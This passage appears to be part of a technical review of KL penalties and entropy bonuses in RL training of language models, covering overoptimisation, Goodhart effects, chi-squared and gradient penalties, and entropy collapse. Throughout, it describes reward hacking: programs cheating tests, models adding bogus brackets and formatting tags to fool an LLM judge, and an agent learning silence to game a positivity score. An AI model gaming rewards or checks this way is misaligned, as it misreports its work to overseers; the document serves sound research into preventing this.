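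In both stable versions, a smaller β gave higher scores, as one might expect when the reward is a reliable check of the answer. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses that slightly older versions of itself generated. Some of those runs were unstable without a penalty, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized them.

### When answers are only right or wrong

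In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives a response 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails. A very large number of policies are equally good under this reward. For example, a model that always repeats one correct solution gets the same average score of 1 as a model that gives a hundred different correct solutions.

Dymetman shows how a KL penalty breaks the tie. The formula for π* multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same number, e^(1/β), so the correct answers keep their proportions relative to one another. If the reference policy is right with probability A, the best policy is right with probability

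A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β))

With β = 1, a model that starts at 10 percent reaches only 23 percent. It needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90 percent, whereas a model that starts at 50 percent needs about 0.45. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate, estimating A from a batch of the reference model's answers, and then calculating β. With the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, the multiplier is e^1000, and the best policy would almost never give a wrong answer to a question the reference can sometimes solve.

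As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. One could sample from it by rerunning the reference model until it gives a correct answer. The filtered model is the closest to the reference of all policies that are always right. Its KL divergence from the reference is −log A, where A is the reference model's accuracy, or 2.3 nats if that accuracy is 10 percent.

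The filter keeps any bad output that passes the check. Suppose 9 percent of the reference model's programs solve a task, 1 percent pass the tests by cheating, and the rest fail. The filtered model would solve the task 90 percent of the time and cheat 10 percent of the time. The penalty preserves the 9-to-1 ratio of real solutions to cheats but doesn't improve it.

In practice, models often don't reach the theoretical optimum. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR made a model more likely to be right on one attempt but sometimes less likely than before training to find a correct answer in many attempts. He attributes this partly to the limits of what a model can represent. A model can easily memorise one correct answer but has difficulty spreading probability over all of them in the right proportions. When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference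 in divergence, so training favours the memorised answer.

He illustrates this with a toy model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model picks its last digit based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49 percent to the other six passing sequences, which the toy model rarely produces.

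Dymetman notes that the same toy model could have come much closer to the filtered model if it had been trained with a different objective that penalises it for missing correct answers. But the version trained that way passed only 39 percent of the time, so in this case more variety meant a large loss of accuracy. A large language model is far less restricted than the toy model, and he presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. Limited capacity only partly explains the collapse, because a version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed when β was small.

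The sum Z is useful in this kind of training, even though it doesn't affect which policy is best. In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a model to match a target of the same form as π*, but with the model's own latest version as the reference. The model also learns to estimate Z for each question. They prove that β log Z is close to the model's current success rate on the question as long as each update is small. This lets them pick questions the model gets right about half the time, which teach it most, without generating extra answers to measure difficulty. They also replay correct answers to questions where the estimate was furthest off. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, their method raised single-attempt accuracy by up to 29 percent relative to GRPO. It also did better than GRPO when the model had many attempts at each problem, a setting where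 RLVR often makes models worse.

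## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction, so an improvement and an exploit can receive the same penalty. The penalty can still protect against reward hacking if exploits tend to lie further from the reference policy than improvements do. Keeping the policy within the right distance would then allow the improvements but rule out the exploits.

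### The penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as training moves a policy away from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its judgements. They then trained a language model to raise a proxy's score and scored the same responses with the gold model.

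The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. The gain in gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the initial one, and α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is not the weight of a penalty). The constant α reflects how fast the gold score rises early on, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, beyond which the trained model is worse than the initial one. Larger proxies had about the same α but a smaller β, so the policy could go further before the gold score began to fall. Policy size mattered much less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion.

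None of these runs had a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so they compare it to early stopping, the practice of ending training before the score gets worse. At the same KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The formula for the best policy explains the higher proxy score, because π* has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference.

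The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They mostly used default values. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The gold model and the proxies were also of the same type, so the experiment would not have revealed any faults they shared.

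Early stopping helps only if the designers know when to stop. In this experiment the researchers could see where the gold score peaked, but in ordinary RLHF the designers see mainly the proxy score, which keeps rising. They can't rely on a standard safe value of KL either. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy only 5.9 nats from the reference, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

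Their curve also suggests an alternative to a stronger penalty. If designers divide the same distance into k stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback at each stage, the predicted gold score rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay constant across stages, which the experiments did not test.

### Huge rewards at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a proxy reward has rare but very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

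Suppose a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time but, with probability c/t, gives a response whose proxy reward exceeds t. Its average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of how much more common those responses are than under the reference. Raising t makes them rarer under the reference, which increases the logarithm, but it also reduces c/t. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero.

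The table shows this for c = 10 with two invented reward distributions. Under the reference policy, the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^−t in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
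| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The same method works for any c, so with a heavy tail the proxy reward has no upper limit even when the KL divergence is close to zero. A policy this close to the reference behaves almost exactly like it, and Kwa and colleagues prove that its true reward, if light-tailed, is no better than the reference's in the limit. Changing the weight β does not help. The sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

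They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence means that knowing a response's quality doesn't help predict the proxy's error on it. They think real reward models break this condition. In one of their examples, a proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes light-tailed errors on middling ones, too high as often as too low. The very highest proxy scores then come mostly from middling responses with large errors, so selecting ever more strongly for a high score brings the average true reward back to where it began.

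To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though those for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference and would gain less than 0.03 points. They could search only a tiny part of the possible strings, but these reward models show little sign of the catastrophic case.

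This does not explain the falling gold scores of 2022, since light tails with independent errors should have prevented them. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell most likely because errors and quality are not independent, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails. The catastrophic case can't arise when the reward is limited, as in RLVR, where a response earns 0 or 1. But a limit can introduce a new fault. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to take the largest gains and losses into account.

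### When the reference only imitates people

Designers trust the reference policy because it learned from human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to a model of people and still behave differently from people.

The difficulty comes from the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Training a model to predict people keeps KL(people‖model) small, which only requires the model to give a reasonable probability to whatever people do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise matches them. KL(people‖model) is then only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model has a KL penalty of zero, although KL(policy‖people) is infinite. A policy that takes the forbidden action every time has a penalty of only 6.9 nats.

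The main theorem in the paper concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people well. A slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and after that predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
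2. Until the event occurs, both programs fit the evidence equally well, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
3. The longer program's share of the weight therefore depends only on its extra length. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the extra length is small.
4. When the event happens, a policy can switch to pursuing reward at a KL cost limited by that extra length, however long it continues afterwards.

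More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to driverless cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of data.

The researchers tested part of this argument with a language model. An agent played the teacher in a written conversation, and the open-weight model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. They first tried a penalty with a constant weight but found none that worked. At low weights, the reward from a successful strategy far outweighed the penalty, and at high weights the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a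 whole conversation.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used very little of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget moving towards silence but got there less reliably.

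Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare the transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of the Mixtral model but was more than 10 nats from human teachers.

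Longer conversations did not make the budget more restrictive. The 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter conversations, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, because the agent had to establish the pattern only once. Developers who look at the average KL per token could miss a change like this, since the average falls as the conversation gets longer.

The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow simple, unhuman behaviour and that reinforcement learning finds it. But the reward was deliberately crude, and the experiment did not test the further claim that high-reward behaviour is usually simple. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. With the remaining probability, the policy asks a person for help. If the true model is among the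 plausible ones, a KL limit against this reference is at least as strict as a limit against the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows a practical way to compute such a reference.

### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for conditions under which keeping a policy close to a trusted one provably prevents reward hacking. They start from the fact that designers usually choose a proxy by thinking of ordinary behaviour and picking a score that correlates with what they want. In one simulator, a few self-driving cars share the roads with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds mean shorter journeys in normal driving. But when the researchers optimised it, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and left the cars on the ramps waiting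 indefinitely.

They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition allows a proxy to be very wrong in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, while Skalse and colleagues' test is so strict that almost every proxy fails it.

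Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in units of its reward's standard deviation under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of μ/μ_base − 1 over what the trained policy does. μ is the trained policy's occupancy measure, the share of its time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted.

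With a correlation of 0.8, for example, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If a policy raises the proxy by 3 standard deviations and its χ² is 16, the true reward must rise by at least (3 − 0.6 × 4)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations. If χ² is 36, the bound is −0.75, and the theorem no longer excludes reward hacking. Maximising the bound amounts to subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with the weight

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

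where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A perfect proxy needs no penalty, and a weak one needs a weight close to σ.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will have a positive bound, and designers can't calculate r exactly without knowing the true reward. The theorem also doesn't cover every proxy used in practice. In the earlier example with honest, padded and exploiting answers, the proxy ranks the padded answer above the honest one, and those two make up 99 percent of the reference policy's answers. If the honest answer is actually the best of the three, the correlation is negative and the theorem doesn't apply.

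That example shows why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL. As β falls from 2 to 0.5 and the exploit takes over, the KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 4.1 nats, while χ² rises from 0.28 to 88. KL grows with the logarithm of the factor by which a response has become more common, while χ² grows with the factor itself. For the same reason, a χ² penalty would close the loophole in the heavy-tailed table, where the KL penalty falls almost to zero from the first row to the last but χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100 million.

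Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should apply to the states a policy reaches, not only to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step barely changes its actions, but it can still leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward in general. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

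The comparison covered five settings: traffic control, lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, diabetes care, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
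|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, the policy did far worse than the base policy in every setting. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this collapse each time, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulations it also prevented nearly all improvement. Penalising states made the largest difference in diabetes care, as expected from the argument. In RLHF, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

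Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that these results use the weight that gave the best true reward, which designers could not have known. Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. They solve for that worst case exactly, and the policy then maximises

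r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the proxy gain in standard deviations. Any policy with a gain of g must have a χ² of at least g², so the formula penalises only the movement beyond this minimum. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 3 and a χ² of 16, it guarantees a true gain of 0.81 standard deviations instead of 0.75. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty's weight is √(1 − r²)/r, which becomes much larger than Laidlaw and colleagues' weight when the proxy is poor. With r = 0.3 and the proxy scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it is 3.2 instead of 0.95.

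Across the same five settings, the new method did better on worst-case reward, as expected since it optimises for that, and stayed competitive on true reward. Software can't calculate χ² between occupancy measures directly, so it trains an extra network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little in their earlier experiments, and that more training reduced the time the policy spent in states the base policy never visited. Choosing r still takes trial and error. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes care.

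### Why some developers dropped the penalty

Some developers stopped using a KL penalty because they were training on automatically checked answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, reports that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it.

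The penalty was originally meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is reliable. A program that compares an answer with the correct one does not become less reliable as the policy moves away. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the penalty may therefore be unnecessary in reasoning training and may hold the policy back too much. Removing it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, set β to zero partly because the policy moved far from its starting point with or without the penalty.

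However, models can also exploit flaws in an automatic check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that other researchers have responded by adding a preference model, or a language model that judges whether a response does what the user meant, but both take extra memory and time during training. A KL penalty would help only in some of these cases. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the penalty ensures that a policy rarely cheats if the reference model rarely cheats and the policy stays very close to it.

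### Resetting the reference or penalising steepness

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep training in regions where the proxy is accurate, without keeping the policy close to its starting point. They suspect that reward hacking often happens at sharp peaks of the proxy. If adding a few brackets to a wrong answer greatly raises its score, the score is probably wrong, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly. They therefore steer the policy towards broad, flat peaks by subtracting a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters.

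Computing the penalty takes one extra step in each update. The software calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to make the reward less steep. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the model needed to write its responses.

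The researchers also tested a simpler method called reference resets, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1-Zero. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. The table shows how often a model's summary scored higher than one written by a person.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
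|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets should have the same effect as a smaller weight. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), so i rounds multiply it by exp(i·r/β), and a single round with weight β/i gives exactly the same policy. In practice, when Ackermann and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model with a range of lower fixed weights, none matched the resets. Lowering the weight in steps, to β/2, then β/3 and so on, helped noticeably but still did not match them.

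The difference must therefore arise before training reaches the optimum. After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. This fits the idea that flat regions are safer, but it shows only that the two changes occurred together. The comparison may also understate what a KL penalty can do, because the researchers added their software's standard KL estimate to the loss, while Shah and colleagues got better results by subtracting an estimate from the reward.

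For general instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the results. A model with 3 billion parameters won 44.2 percent of comparisons after training without a penalty, 49.2 percent with resets, 52.8 percent with an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty also came first with two smaller models, by one or two points. Its advantage was greatest when the reward model was poor, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

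These results complicate the 2022 finding that a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, including those with no penalty, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points. This may be the sensitivity to settings that Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned about.

Experiments on school mathematics problems gave the clearest evidence on whether dropping the penalty is safe. The researchers trained two small Qwen models, using either a program that checked the final answer or a language model that judged it. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model actually solved.

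| Source of the reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer check | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the answer check, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one, which supports the developers' decision to remove it. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without a penalty. Models added superfluous brackets and made-up formatting tags, which raised the judge's score for wrong answers. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage. The researchers had not tuned its weight for these tasks, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap to the gradient penalty.

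Even the answer check allowed mild reward hacking. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, but several rewards for correct formatting were together worth up to 3. Without a penalty, the smaller model concentrated on the formatting, which was easier to learn. The gradient penalty made its formatting slightly worse and its answers more accurate.

On a harder set of competition problems, the gradient penalty raised overall accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 percent. Without it, accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. With the penalty, accuracy rose in both groups.

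The theory behind the gradient penalty is weaker than these results. The proof assumes that actions vary continuously, that the policy chooses them from a bell curve of fixed width, and that similar actions have similar true rewards. Language models choose from separate tokens, and in mathematics changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a proxy could have a broad, flat peak in the wrong place. The gradient penalty would then steer the policy towards the exploit, and a small gradient would be a false sign that training was going well. They did not encounter such a proxy, but the largest model they trained had 3 billion parameters.

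## What does an entropy bonus do, and why is it hard to set?

An entropy bonus raises a policy's score for spreading its probability over many actions. In a given situation, the policy's entropy is

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

A policy's entropy, H(π), is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and log n if it picks each of n actions equally often. With the bonus, training maximises E[r] + αH(π), where E[r] is the expected reward and α is the weight on the entropy.

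This is the same as a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly. If π_ref(a) is 1/n for every action, then KL(π‖π_ref) equals log n − H(π), so

αH(π) = α log n − α·KL(π‖uniform)

Training cannot change log n, so the bonus and the penalty have the same best policy. That policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α), by the formula for π*. The table shows the result for a choice between an action worth 1 point and one worth nothing.

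| Weight α | Better action | Worse action | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Without the bonus, the best policy would always pick the better action. So, unlike a potential-based reward, an entropy bonus changes the best policy as long as its weight is above zero.

### Exploration and robustness

In 1991, Williams and Peng used reinforcement learning to search for the maximum of a function, and added an entropy term to stop the search from settling too early on a poor answer. DeepMind's A3C, a 2016 algorithm that trained agents on Atari games, used an entropy bonus for the same purpose. Soft actor-critic, which researchers at Berkeley published in 2018, made entropy part of the long-term goal, so the agent also prefers situations that will leave it several good options later.

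Designers who want the entropy bonus only for exploration can reduce it to zero once the agent has learned the task. The bonus may also make the agent more robust, but only if the final policy stays random. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle that was not there during training. The policy from standard training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, some of which still worked.

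Eysenbach and Levine prove that, when the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, a policy's reward plus its entropy equals the lowest reward it would get under a certain set of altered reward functions. They assume that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. A single-choice version, which holds up to a constant, shows why. Suppose an opponent can lower the reward of each action by an amount d (or raise it, if d is negative), as long as the average of e^d over the actions is at most 1. The opponent does the most damage by lowering rewards most for the actions the policy favours, which reduces the policy's average reward by exactly KL(π‖uniform).

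In the two-action example, the opponent can reduce the expected reward of the 73 percent policy to 0.62 points, and that of a policy that almost always picks the better action to 0.31. But the opponent can never lower one action's reward by more than α log n, which is 0.69 points here. The guarantee therefore covers modest errors in the reward, but not an exploit that the proxy overrates by several points.

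A separate theorem covers changes to the environment, such as the new obstacle. It assumes that all rewards are positive and that the environment's randomness has finite entropy. The designers must also train on a more pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a bonus for actions whose outcomes are unpredictable. The entropy objective then gives a lower bound on performance in the worst of a set of similar environments, and the set is larger when the policy has more entropy. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not robust under the reward it was trained on, and that the protection appears only when α is relatively large.

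### Why training for correct answers reduces entropy

For language models that learn to reason, the main concern is exploration. Researchers usually track the average entropy of the model's next-token choices, and in RLVR it often falls close to zero early in training, which they call entropy collapse.

Training strengthens a successful answer more when the model already gives that answer often. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 20 percent of the time, and is wrong the remaining 20 percent. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both methods score 0.2 above average. This difference from the average is called the advantage. A basic update changes each option's logit, the number from which the model calculates its probability, in proportion to the probability times the advantage. That gives +0.12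 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.16 for the wrong answers. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B although both are correct, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio of their probabilities at 3 to 1.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule that entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages or unlikely tokens have low ones, and rises when unlikely tokens have high advantages or likely tokens have low ones. In their runs, the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit was mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trace most of the fall to tokens with positive advantages.

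According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73 percent of their entropy and made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers fitted the relation between a model's test score R and its entropy H with

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants for each model. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 60, a model would score 24 percent at an entropy of 0.6, 33 percent at 0.3, and 40 percent at zero. The score could rise no further, because no entropy would be left. Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for performance.

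The curve describes training without intervention, so it doesn't show that entropy must fall for accuracy to rise. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus whose weight rose whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first and then recovered to that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising. Without the bonus, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off at a lower score.

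Collapse also makes a model overconfident. In the same experiments, training raised the probabilities the model gave to both its correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. Fixed bonuses with weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this effect, and a negative weight made it worse.

### Why a single weight can fail at both ends

*Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) notes that many recent training recipes leave the bonus out. A small weight does not prevent entropy from collapsing, a large one can make it explode, and a weight that helps can become harmful after a slight change of model or dataset.

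The size of the vocabulary explains part of this sensitivity. Qwen2.5-7B, a model used in many of these experiments, chooses each token from 152,064 possibilities. Suppose one token earns 1 point and all the others earn 0. At α = 0.2, the best policy picks the right token only 0.1 percent of the time, whereas with two actions it picked the better one 99.3 percent of the time. It picks the right token 13 percent of the time at α = 0.1 and 99 percent at α = 0.06.

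When the weight α is too large, a model can score higher by producing random text than by solving problems. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and the software averages the entropy over all the tokens in a response. Tokens chosen uniformly at random have an entropy of 11.9 nats, so with α = 0.05 gibberish scores 0.60 points. A model that solves 20 percent of the problems with an entropy of 0.3 nats scores only about 0.22. With α = 0.01, the gibberish scores 0.12 and the model 0.20. If the software sums the entropy instead of averaging it, 1,000 tokens of gibberish score about 600 points with α = 0.05.

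Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, give a mathematical account of why long responses are especially vulnerable. Their proposition has three steps:

1. The gradient of the entropy contains a factor of 1 + log π(a) for each token a. For rare tokens, this factor gets larger in size as the token gets rarer.
2. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more. In a vocabulary of V tokens, at least V − 1/δ are rarer than that.
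3. The factors for these rare tokens therefore add up to at least (V − 1/δ)·|1 + log δ| in size.

For Qwen2.5-7B and δ = 0.001, there are at least 151,064 rare tokens, and the total is about 892,000. In practice the distribution is even more lopsided, since on average fewer than five tokens had a probability above one in a million. The bonus applies the same pressure at every token of a response, and a single nonsensical token can disrupt all the reasoning that follows it.

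The total differs from the size of the actual update, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because the gradient for a token's logit also includes the token's own probability. The bonus therefore pushes the logit of a one-in-a-million token with a strength of only about 0.00001. The proposition shows which tokens the bonus favours, but the evidence that training becomes unstable comes from experiments. In one experiment, a weight of 0.05 drove the policy towards uniform choice.

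Hu and colleagues propose encouraging variety between whole responses instead. During training, they add a random number to half of the prompts and reward the model for being predictable given that number. They keep a weaker entropy bonus on the ordinary prompts. Across four models, the method raised average scores by 0.2 to 4.0 points over GRPO.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes both kinds of failure in one project, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model's attempts at each question became so similar that they earned similar rewards, which left GRPO little to learn from. The next two versions added an entropy bonus, but entropy collapsed again when the bonus had a low weight, and the model produced incoherent text when the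 weight was high.

Verma concludes that no constant weight can work, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. That conclusion is based on one author's small runs on one task, and Jin and colleagues did slow the collapse with fixed weights. A workable constant can therefore exist, but the safe range may be narrow and may differ between projects.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

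Some methods preserve entropy by changing how the model learns from rewards. PPO and GRPO already limit each update through clipping. Under the usual setting, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 percent. A token that starts at 80 percent can reach 96 percent, but one that starts at 1 percent can reach only 1.2 percent, so rare tokens gain slowly even when they lead to good results.

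Clip-Higher, from a 2025 training recipe called DAPO, raises the upper limit to 28 percent and leaves the lower one unchanged. When Jin and colleagues tested it, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that suitable limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. But in Verma's fourth version, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse.

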